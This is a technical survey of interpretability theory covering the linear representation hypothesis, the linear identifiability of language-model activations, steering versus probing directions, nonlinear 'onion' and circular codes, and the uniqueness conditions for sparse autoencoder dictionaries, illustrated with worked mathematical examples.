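Adding a steering direction v for gender to h must raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds for any separable concept. This requires v·w to be positive when w is the measuring direction for gender and zero when w is the measuring direction for a separable concept.

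The best direction for reading a concept is generally not the best one for changing it. Suppose gender is measured along the direction (1, 0) and French-versus-English along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises both the gender reading and the French reading by 1. The correct direction for steering gender is (1, −1), which raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the French reading unchanged.

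A probe trained on labelled text can differ from both. If French text were disproportionately about men, the probe could learn that correlation, whereas word pairs that differ only in gender would not contain it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a direction that separates inputs can even be causally unrelated to one that steers outputs.

The definition by word pairs is precise but narrow. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no specific token pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the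 definition to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", by giving each one a vector. A category then becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape. The original definition also covers only the final activations, although researchers often steer at earlier layers.

### What next-word prediction leaves open

Training on text affects h and u only through the predicted probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A, replace every activation vector h with Ah, and replace every output vector u with (Aᵀ)⁻¹u. The new logit is

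(Ah)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹u = hᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹u = hᵀu.

Every logit is the same as before, so the two versions have the same loss on any text. For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, A contains about 16.8 million free numbers. (Adding one fixed vector to all the output vectors also changes nothing, because it shifts all logits equally.)

Training an autoencoder determines its activations only up to an invertible function. Next-word prediction leaves much less ambiguity, because the step from activations to logits is linear by design. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models make the same predictions and their output vectors are diverse enough, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

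The proof is short. Let h and h′ be the two models' activations for the same text. Both models give any two tokens a and b the same probability ratio, so

h′·(u′_a − u′_b) = h·(u_a − u_b).

If h has d entries, choose d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Make these differences the columns of matrices L and L′. The d equations become L′ᵀh′ = Lᵀh, and solving them gives

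h′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh.

The matrix multiplying h doesn't depend on the text, so the same linear map relates the two models for every text. Diversity here means that such pairs exist, which requires at least d + 1 tokens. LLaMA-2 meets this minimum, with about 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues also trained models on finite data and found that the models' activations became closer to linearly related as the dataset, the networks and the training time grew.

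*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have different dimensions. Part of the activation vector may then have no effect on the predictions. For example, if every output vector has the same entry in some coordinate, the network can put any nonlinear function of the text there without changing any probability. A linear map still relates the parts of the two models' activation vectors that do affect predictions.

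Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text and record how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no". If a linear probe can read that probability from the activations for the text alone, this is an example of a linear property. Marconato and colleagues prove that such a property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none, as long as it involves only the part of the activations that affects predictions.

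Within the part of the space that affects predictions, "luckiest" minus "lucky" is parallel to "easiest" minus "easy" exactly when the two pairs' log-odds are proportional across all contexts. This property depends only on predictions, so equivalent models share it. Outside that part, the vectors can point in any direction. Published plots of whole vectors often show parallel differences, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may happen to hold in these models, or that training favours some equivalent models over others.

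Both theorems assume that the two models predict exactly the same probabilities. Real models don't, partly because this kind of model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, even sequences that never occur in real text.

### Angles and lengths

A linear map can greatly change the angle between two vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate and halving the second turns them into (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their dot product is then 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and each has squared length 4.25, so their cosine similarity is 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88. If the vectors stood for sentiment and formality in two models that write the same text, a researcher studying the first model would report that the concepts are unrelated, and one studying the second would report that they are very similar.

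Stretching the activation space doesn't change a probe's readings if the probe's weights change to compensate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the rule: when activations change from h to Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe's weights w become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), and A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The steering vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe's weights become (0.5, 2). Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.47, but adding the steering vector still raises the probe's reading by 2.

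| Claim about a model | Does it hold in every equivalent model? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the concept | Yes, with adjusted weights |
| Adding v raises the probe's reading by 2 | Yes, because w·v is unchanged |
| The differences for several word pairs are parallel | Yes |
| The concept occupies a two-dimensional subspace | Yes |
| Two concepts are orthogonal | No |
| One steering vector is longer than another | Not in general |
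| Two activation vectors are nearest neighbours | No |
| The concept lies along the direction of greatest variance | No |

The table assumes that the diversity condition holds; otherwise the claims marked "yes" are guaranteed only for the part of the activations that affects predictions.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook these distinctions because computers store probe weights and steering vectors as the same kind of list. Using probe weights as a steering vector assumes a particular geometry. How a researcher finds a direction can also matter. A difference of averages changes from v to Av, as it should, but researchers commonly penalise large probe weights, which makes the results depend on the coordinates.

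Deleting a direction also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. In work on refusal, Arditi and co-authors took a difference of average activations, then tested both adding it to activations and projecting it out. With v = (1, 1) and an activation vector of (3, 1), projecting out v subtracts 2v. After the stretch, the same procedure subtracts about 2.9 times the stretched v, so the two researchers would make different edits when deleting "the same direction".

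Yao and colleagues say that anyone who attributes a trained network's geometry to something more general must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. They don't require this for statements about that network alone, because it has definite angles and someone editing it doesn't need to care about networks nobody has trained.

Training may fix the angles between directions more tightly than the loss requires. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M and found that arbitrary linear maps matched them only somewhat better than rotations with a common scale, which preserve angles. However, one pair of small models can't establish this for other models.

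The ambiguity exists in attention even within one architecture. An attention layer uses dot products between "query" and "key" vectors to weight earlier positions. In ordinary attention, changing the weights so that each query q becomes Aq and each key k becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹k, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the network's output unchanged. Rotary position encoding, common in recent models, allows fewer such changes but still allows some. These changes can alter the cosine similarities between keys, so those similarities aren't properties of the function the network computes.

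### An inner product that respects concepts

Park and colleagues respond to the ambiguity by choosing an inner product, which is a rule for computing angles and lengths. Any suitable matrix M defines one by replacing w·w′ with wᵀMw′. They call an inner product causal if it makes the measuring directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

In the earlier example, gender had the measuring direction (1, 0) and language had (1, 1). These are orthogonal under the inner product defined by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying gender's measuring direction by this matrix gives its steering direction, (1, −1). More generally, Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts measuring directions into steering directions if there are enough separable concepts.

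Finding M from a complete list of concepts would be impractical, so they also assume that if a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French, this reveals little about its gender. The simplest matrix that fits this assumption is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

This choice removes the dependence on coordinates. If A changes the output vectors, it also changes their covariance, and the two effects cancel in wᵀMw′. These angles are therefore the same in equivalent models, even though ordinary angles differ.

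Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal doesn't determine M uniquely. The requirement places d(d − 1)/2 constraints on M, which leaves d of its free numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these, and they pick the simplest option.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that include verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For each word pair, it estimates the concept's direction from the other pairs and checks whether the left-out pair matches it. The match was much better than for random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The directions for most concepts were nearly orthogonal, while those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were less so.

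Steering also worked. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender direction changed it to "Queen", and adding twice as much changed it to "queen".

The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems. Golechha and co-authors argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality and polytopes reported in this line of work appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. High dimension explains part of this. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal by default. Multiplying by an inverse covariance matrix can add to the effect because it evens out the variance across directions. The steering results are harder to dismiss because they involve changing one concept and checking that others stay the same.

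### Why linear structure arises

The results on equivalent models show that if one model has certain linear properties, its equivalents have them too, but they don't show that any model has them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain where these properties come from. They assume that text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts, that a context determines only some of them, and that the next token determines them all.

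If a model has learned the same male-to-female odds for every word pair in all contexts that leave gender open, then h·(u_queen − u_king) equals h·(u_woman − u_man) for the activation vector h of every such context. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space spanned by these activation vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but real concepts often aren't.

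A second mechanism applies when the context does determine gender. The wrong word should then have probability zero, which would require an infinite difference between logits. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore keeps lengthening u_queen − u_king, and this vector turns towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every male-female word pair, so their difference vectors become parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss with the activation vectors held fixed. In their simulations, linear structure also appeared when concepts depended on one another in randomly chosen ways.

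They argue that the same tendency of gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal in the ordinary sense. If so, the angles between concepts in trained models could be meaningful, even though the loss would allow any other angles.

In trained networks, the directions that represent a concept in different contexts are often not perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, explain why this can happen. In their model, inputs vary in shape and colour. They compute the cosine similarity α between the direction from circles to squares among red objects and the corresponding direction among blue objects, so α = 1 when the linear structure is perfect. In a convolutional network trained on images, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

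They solve a two-layer linear network exactly, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the output layer. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour relative to the strength of shape alone, with one value for the inputs and another for the training targets. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

If both values are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If the targets give shape and colour separately, ν_target is 0 and α reaches 1. In this theory, depth increases α, and the nonlinear functions between layers reduce it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this reduction in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

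Imperfect alignment makes probes less reliable in new settings. Under the paper's approximation, if a probe for shape trained on red objects would misclassify 2.3% of blue ones at α = 1, it would misclassify about 11.5% at α = 0.6. Like any cosine, α can change under a linear change of coordinates, but a value of 1 stays the same because linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel.

### Circles and onions

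Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels and co-authors found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. If the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection, 0.62, onto the direction pointing towards Monday, so distinguishing them requires a second direction. Moving forward two days then means rotating around the circle rather than adding a fixed vector.

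The circle still fits a broad version of the hypothesis, since it lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. A linear map may turn the circle into an ellipse, but it preserves the subspace and the order of the days. The circle does contradict the stronger claim that every concept is a single direction.

"Onion" codes are a more serious exception. Csordás and co-authors trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the result as a code in which a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred and the vector's order of magnitude stores the symbol's position.

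A simplified version shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose a network stores two symbols, each +1 or −1, as the first plus 0.1 times the second. The four possible codes are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. In that order, the second symbol is −1, +1, −1 and +1, so no threshold separates its two values. The network can read the second symbol only by working out the first and subtracting it.

A model can also seem to represent a concept nonlinearly because researchers chose the wrong variable. Li and co-authors trained a GPT model on moves in the board game Othello and concluded that it represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and co-authors then found a linear representation by probing for whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

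### The search for a nonlinear variable that a language model uses

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no causal variable was known to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Onion codes were found in small networks trained on one artificial task, and the circles lie in linear subspaces, so neither contradicts this.

The closest case since then is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about days, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Days and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

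Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output change in the natural order. The search didn't use any information about the curve, but the resulting path still followed it.

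Distance along the curve also correlated more strongly with distance between the model's outputs than straight-line distance did. For age, the correlations were 0.999 along the curve and only 0.36 in a straight line. The gap was smaller for weekdays, at 0.99 and 0.89.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure of straight-line steering. A language model predicted numbers that followed a bell curve, and the researchers tried to move the curve's centre from 300 towards 700. When the centre reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide, because the activations had left the curved path that corresponds to bell curves of the right width.

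Position along the weekday loop is a nonlinear function of a pretrained language model's activations, and changing it changes the model's answer in an orderly way. But this falls short of the example that was missing in 2025. The seven weekday averages fit in a flat subspace with at most six dimensions, so a researcher could still move between weekdays by swapping the contents of a linear subspace. Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced the whole activation vector at each step, so their experiment doesn't isolate the weekday from everything else stored in that vector. A decisive case would be a variable that the model uses but that no linear subspace can isolate, like the second symbol in an onion code.

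A model can use a variable nonlinearly even if it represents that variable linearly. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) finds that representations of instructions at different layers combine nonlinearly in their effect on the output, but each could still be linear within its own layer. But Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence that networks encode relevant information nonlinearly. That is a reason to search with nonlinear maps, although a flexible enough map can find a variable in any network.

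## Concepts as elements of a sparse dictionary

Researchers build a probe or a steering vector for a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also represents concepts as directions, but it learns a dictionary of thousands or even millions of directions at once from unlabelled activation vectors. Researchers then try to work out what a dictionary element stands for by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

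### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores many more than n features by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, since a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

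When features share dimensions, a dot product that reads one feature also includes a little of every other active feature. If 40 features are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps of about 1/64 each partly cancel and leave a typical error of √40/64, or about 0.1, so a feature that is present is easy to distinguish from one that is absent. With 4,000 active features, the typical error is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition is therefore only practical if few features are active at a time, and SAEs exploit this sparsity.

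The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, as Lecomte and co-authors showed in 2024. Dictionary learning can also produce readable features from activations without superposition, so readable features are not evidence for superposition.

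### The case for learning a dictionary

The best argument for SAEs is that networks may use concepts that no researcher would think to look for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A small transformer that learned modular addition used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who probed it for the carrying that people do on paper would have looked for the wrong variables. Other networks predict the structure of proteins, a task that people can't do, so researchers have no human list of concepts to start from.

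A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a predefined list of concepts. Researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of features from language models, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. In protein models, some SAE features correlate with binding sites.

Most of the founding results date from 2023 and 2024. Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. found that the elements of a learned dictionary were easier to interpret than neurons, and Templeton et al. later scaled up the method. Other groups have since published dictionaries for the Gemma and Llama models. Variants of the SAE include transcoders, which predict the output of one of the network's blocks from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or for two models at once. Barez et al. report that better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably improve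 results on practical tasks. Much recent research is therefore about how far the features depend on the tool and whether the network uses them at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE computes a code z with m coefficients, where m is usually several times n, and rebuilds x from it:

z = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz + b′.

The columns of D are the dictionary elements. The encoder matrix W produces one reading per element, and the function σ sets most readings to zero. In their work on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues used a typical setup with activation vectors of 768 entries, a dictionary of 4,096 elements and 40 active elements per token.

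The original training objective is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, known as the L1 norm, multiplied by a weight λ. The number of nonzero coefficients measures sparsity more directly, but a small change in a coefficient almost never changes that number, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The elements must also have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every coefficient and double every element, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

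The L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. Suppose x is exactly one dictionary element, so the correct coefficient is 1. The loss for a coefficient z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1. This shrinkage is one reason researchers developed other ways to enforce sparsity.

Suppose the readings for four elements are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3.

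- A ReLU SAE sets negative readings to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to push the rest down. Here it keeps the first three.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each element and keeps any reading above it at full size. If every threshold is 0.5, it keeps 0.9 and 0.6.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings and needs no penalty. If k is 1, it keeps only 0.9.

A variant called BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more elements than a simple one. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

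### When a known dictionary gives unique codes

SAEs are a recent form of dictionary learning, which has a mature theory of uniqueness. In the easier half of the theory, the dictionary is known and the question is whether a vector could have two different sparse codes. A code is s-sparse if it has at most s nonzero coefficients.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a condition for sparse codes to be unique, based on the spark of the dictionary. The spark is the smallest number of dictionary elements that are linearly dependent. If it is greater than 2s, each signal has at most one code with s or fewer nonzero entries.

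To prove uniqueness, suppose two s-sparse codes z and z′ give the same vector, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2s nonzero coefficients. If the codes were different, this would be a linear dependence among at most 2s dictionary elements, which is impossible because the spark of D is greater than 2s. So z = z′.

The condition can't be weakened. If some 2s elements are linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives two s-sparse codes for the same vector.

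In n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. A random Gaussian dictionary reaches this maximum with probability one. In 768 dimensions, this spark would make codes with up to 384 active elements unique, which seems more than enough for an SAE that uses 40. But finding the spark of a trained dictionary would require searching a vast number of subsets. The spark also doesn't distinguish elements that are almost dependent from elements that are fully independent.

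Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two elements, written μ. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so s-sparse codes are unique if

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but under this condition two standard algorithms are guaranteed to find it. One adds dictionary elements greedily, and the other minimises the L1 norm of the code.

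However, the guarantee is too weak for a typical SAE. The coherence of m elements in n dimensions can't be lower than √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 4,096 elements in 768 dimensions, this limit is about 0.033, so even for the best possible dictionary of that size, coherence guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to 15 active elements. The codes of an SAE with 40 active elements may still be unique, but this guarantee doesn't cover them.

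The restricted isometry property deals with near misses. A dictionary has it if, for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Suppose this holds for all 2s-sparse vectors, and two s-sparse codes, z and z′, each reconstruct x with an error of at most ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so z and z′ differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), which is small when the reconstruction error is small. Verifying this property requires checking every group of 2s dictionary elements.

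### Three vectors at 120 degrees

A dictionary of three unit vectors in the plane shows how these conditions work:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of the three vectors are linearly independent, but v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, so the spark is 3, the maximum in two dimensions. Each pair has an absolute cosine similarity of 1/2, which is the lowest coherence possible for three vectors in the plane.

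Codes with one active element are unique, because the spark is 3, which is greater than 2. Codes with two active elements are not unique, since that would require a spark above 4. Because v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, the vector 2v₁ + v₂ can also be written as v₁ − v₃ or as −v₂ − 2v₃. If the elements stood for three concepts, a researcher couldn't tell from the activations which two of them were present.

Most SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, which removes the ambiguity here. Of the three codes for 2v₁ + v₂, only the first has no negative coefficient. The three vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and every point has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active elements, the one that uses the vectors on either side of it.

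Requiring nonnegative coefficients doesn't always make the code unique. Setting two different codes for the same vector equal gives a linear dependence among the elements. In the example, all the coefficients in the only dependence have the same sign, so two different nonnegative codes with two elements each can't represent the same vector. They can if the elements point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The point (2, 1) is then 2 times the first element plus the third, but it is also the first element plus √2 times the second. The L1 penalty is lower for the second code, whose coefficients sum to 2.41 instead of 3, but the first could still be the true one.

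### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

An SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proves that sparsity can determine both. If the data come exactly from s-sparse codes, the dictionary has a spark above 2s and the data are rich enough, then any other dictionary and codes that satisfy the same conditions match the true ones up to permutation and scaling. The result holds even when there are more concepts than dimensions.

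"Rich enough" is a demanding condition. Every possible combination of s elements must occur in at least s + 1 data points. Any s + 1 points that share a combination must span exactly s dimensions, and any other s + 1 points must span s + 1 dimensions.

The dictionary can be recovered because all the data points that use the same s elements lie in one s-dimensional subspace. Since s + 1 points would almost never fall into such a subspace by chance, the subspaces can be identified from the data. Two subspaces that share all but one of their elements overlap in a subspace with one dimension fewer, and repeated intersections leave single lines, each containing one dictionary element. The data don't determine the elements' lengths or signs, although nonnegative coefficients fix the signs.

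In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) removed the conditions on the rival dictionary, which may be any dictionary of the same size with s-sparse codes. For a given dictionary with a large enough spark, (s + 1)·C(m, s) random data points suffice for unique recovery with probability one, where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the m elements and the points are spread evenly over these combinations. A specially constructed set of s·C(m, s)² codes works for all such dictionaries at once.

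With 16 elements and three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so these numbers are 2,240 and 940,800. With 4,096 elements and 40 active, even the smaller number is above 10⁹⁸, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. No training set could meet the theorem's condition for an SAE of ordinary size. However, Hillar and Sommer stress that their numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and that experiments suggest much less data can be enough.

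### Where trained autoencoders leave the theorem

The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, but SAEs leave a substantial error. For the language model Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues scaled activation vectors to length one and measured an average squared error of 0.166 with a standard TopK SAE. The typical distance between a vector and its reconstruction was therefore about 0.4. With ε = 0.4, the bound from the restricted isometry property allows two codes to differ by at least 0.8, which is almost the length of the vector.

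The encoder is another weakness. Finding a sparse code normally takes an iterative algorithm, but a standard SAE takes one linear reading per element and then decides which readings to keep. The three vectors at 120 degrees show why this can't work in general, even when nonnegative codes are unique. The coefficient of v₁ should be 1 for each of the vectors v₁, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ + v₃, so adding v₂, v₃ or both must not change the reading. But v₂ + v₃ = −v₁, so adding both to 2v₁ gives v₁. The reading must then be the same for v₁ and 2v₁, although the correct coefficients are 1 and 2. Switching from ReLU to JumpReLU or TopK doesn't help, because they use the same linear readings.

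Nelson and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from a weak encoder. They generated noiseless data from a random dictionary of 4,096 elements, so an exact sparse code always existed. The usual one-step encoder had a squared error of 0.318, and an encoder that refined its code over five steps reduced it to 0.001. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the error only from 0.179 to 0.148. The weak encoder explains nearly all of the error on the artificial data but little of it on the real activations, where nobody knows whether an exact sparse dictionary of that size exists.

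The training objective doesn't guarantee a large spark either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK training can satisfy the condition. They prove that the spark is large enough if the SAE has a "round-trip property", meaning that encoding a vector built from any k-sparse code returns the same code. They expect training to encourage this property. But if k is at least 2 and the dictionary has more elements than dimensions, the property can hold only approximately, or only for some codes. As with the three vectors, a one-step encoder would need a reading for each element that the other elements don't affect, and n dimensions allow at most n such readings.

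An approximate version may be enough in easy cases. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 elements in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave a TopK SAE the correct values of m and k, which nobody knows for a language model. The elements the TopK SAE learned had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for an L1 SAE.

Trained dictionaries also tend to contain pairs of elements that point in nearly opposite directions. If two elements were exactly opposite, the spark would be 2 and the coherence 1, so the classical theory wouldn't guarantee unique codes even when only one element is active.

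A weaker requirement may be more realistic. Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly unique if the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of elements that occur in the data, those combinations are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small. They also prove that the dictionary alone doesn't always determine the codes. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different elements on some inputs. Two researchers using the same dictionary could therefore disagree about which concepts are present in a sentence.

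### What each architecture assumes about concepts

The choice of σ affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows this by examining the region of activation space where each element is active. For an element to stand for one concept, its region has to match the region the concept occupies.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, an element is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose sentiment lies along a single direction, with lukewarm reviews between the positive and negative ones. Any element that is active on all the lukewarm reviews is then also active on either the positive or the negative ones, so no single element can represent the concept "lukewarm review".

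In a TopK SAE, an element is active when its reading is among the k largest. Without offsets, doubling an activation vector doubles every reading and leaves the same elements active. The region where an element is active therefore depends on the vector's direction and looks like a pyramid with its tip at the origin. Because k is the same for all inputs, this design assumes that every concept needs the same number of elements.

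| SAE | Where an element is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Ones that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | In pyramids of directions | Ones separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Ones separated by distance |

SpaDE, a design by Hindupur and colleagues, measures the distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned points. It then converts these distances into coefficients that are nonnegative, sum to one, and are mostly zero. The number of nonzero coefficients can vary from input to input.

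They tested the predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. On clusters in the plane, they scored how well single elements picked out each concept, where 1 was perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 on both. Another experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five.

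The experiments show that a concept can be missing from a dictionary because of the SAE's design, even if the network represents it clearly. They don't show that SpaDE is the right choice for language models, because Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to break the other SAEs' assumptions and considered only mutually exclusive concepts. SpaDE is itself built on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept into overly specific pieces. In Squires and Ravikumar's framework, a researcher has to state such assumptions openly, as part of the set of allowed concept distributions.

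The difference between directions and points also matters for curved concepts, such as the circle of weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways to capture such a curve. A standard SAE can use a few directions whose span contains the whole circle, so its dictionary might have no element for Tuesday. The nonnegative combinations of these directions fill a cone. A point-based SAE can place landmarks along the circle, perhaps one for each day, and its reconstructions stay inside the flat-sided shape with the landmarks as corners.

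### What the sparsity penalty favours

Correlated concepts would still be a problem even with a perfect encoder. The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of elements to occur, but in text the concept "labrador" never occurs without the concept "dog".

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by orthogonal unit vectors d and l. Texts about other dogs have the activation vector d, and texts about labradors have d + l. A dictionary with the elements d and l describes the labrador texts with two coefficients of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. Replacing l with (d + l)/√2 gives a dictionary that describes them with a single coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly and have the same penalty on the other texts, so the second has the lower loss. However, its "dog" element has a coefficient of zero on texts about labradors.

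Chanin and co-authors found gaps of this kind in real SAEs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the general rule. The analysis covers nonnegative codes with an L1 penalty and assumes an ideal encoder, so any distortion comes from the objective itself. Take two elements i and j at an angle θ, each inactive on some inputs, and let a be the average coefficient of j over all the data. If the dictionary is optimal, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values that

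zⱼ/a − 1

takes on inputs where i is inactive. So j still has to vary enough when i is switched off. For orthogonal elements, −cos θ is 0, which means that j must sometimes reach at least its average level without i. Independent sparse concepts easily pass this test. A labrador element never activates without the dog element, so the only possible value is −1. Then cos θ must be 1, and the two elements would have to point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain an element that is active only when another one is.

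Dorrell checked this on an SAE trained on activations from GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs formed by its 3,700 sufficiently active elements broke the rule on the kind of web text used for training. No pair broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one element that responded to occasional French loan words in the training data was active very widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical element was active.

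An SAE's training objective would remove strict hierarchies from its dictionary even if the network had them, so their absence from the dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks them. This conclusion is limited because Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and the tests on GPT-2 covered pairs and samples of up to 100 elements rather than the whole dictionary at once.

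The same analysis explains the pairs of elements that point in opposite directions. A one-dimensional quantity that stays at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs needs only one element when the penalty is small. If it is above that value on more than half of the inputs, the best solution measures it from its median and uses one element for each side. Sun and co-authors found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they allowed negative coefficients.

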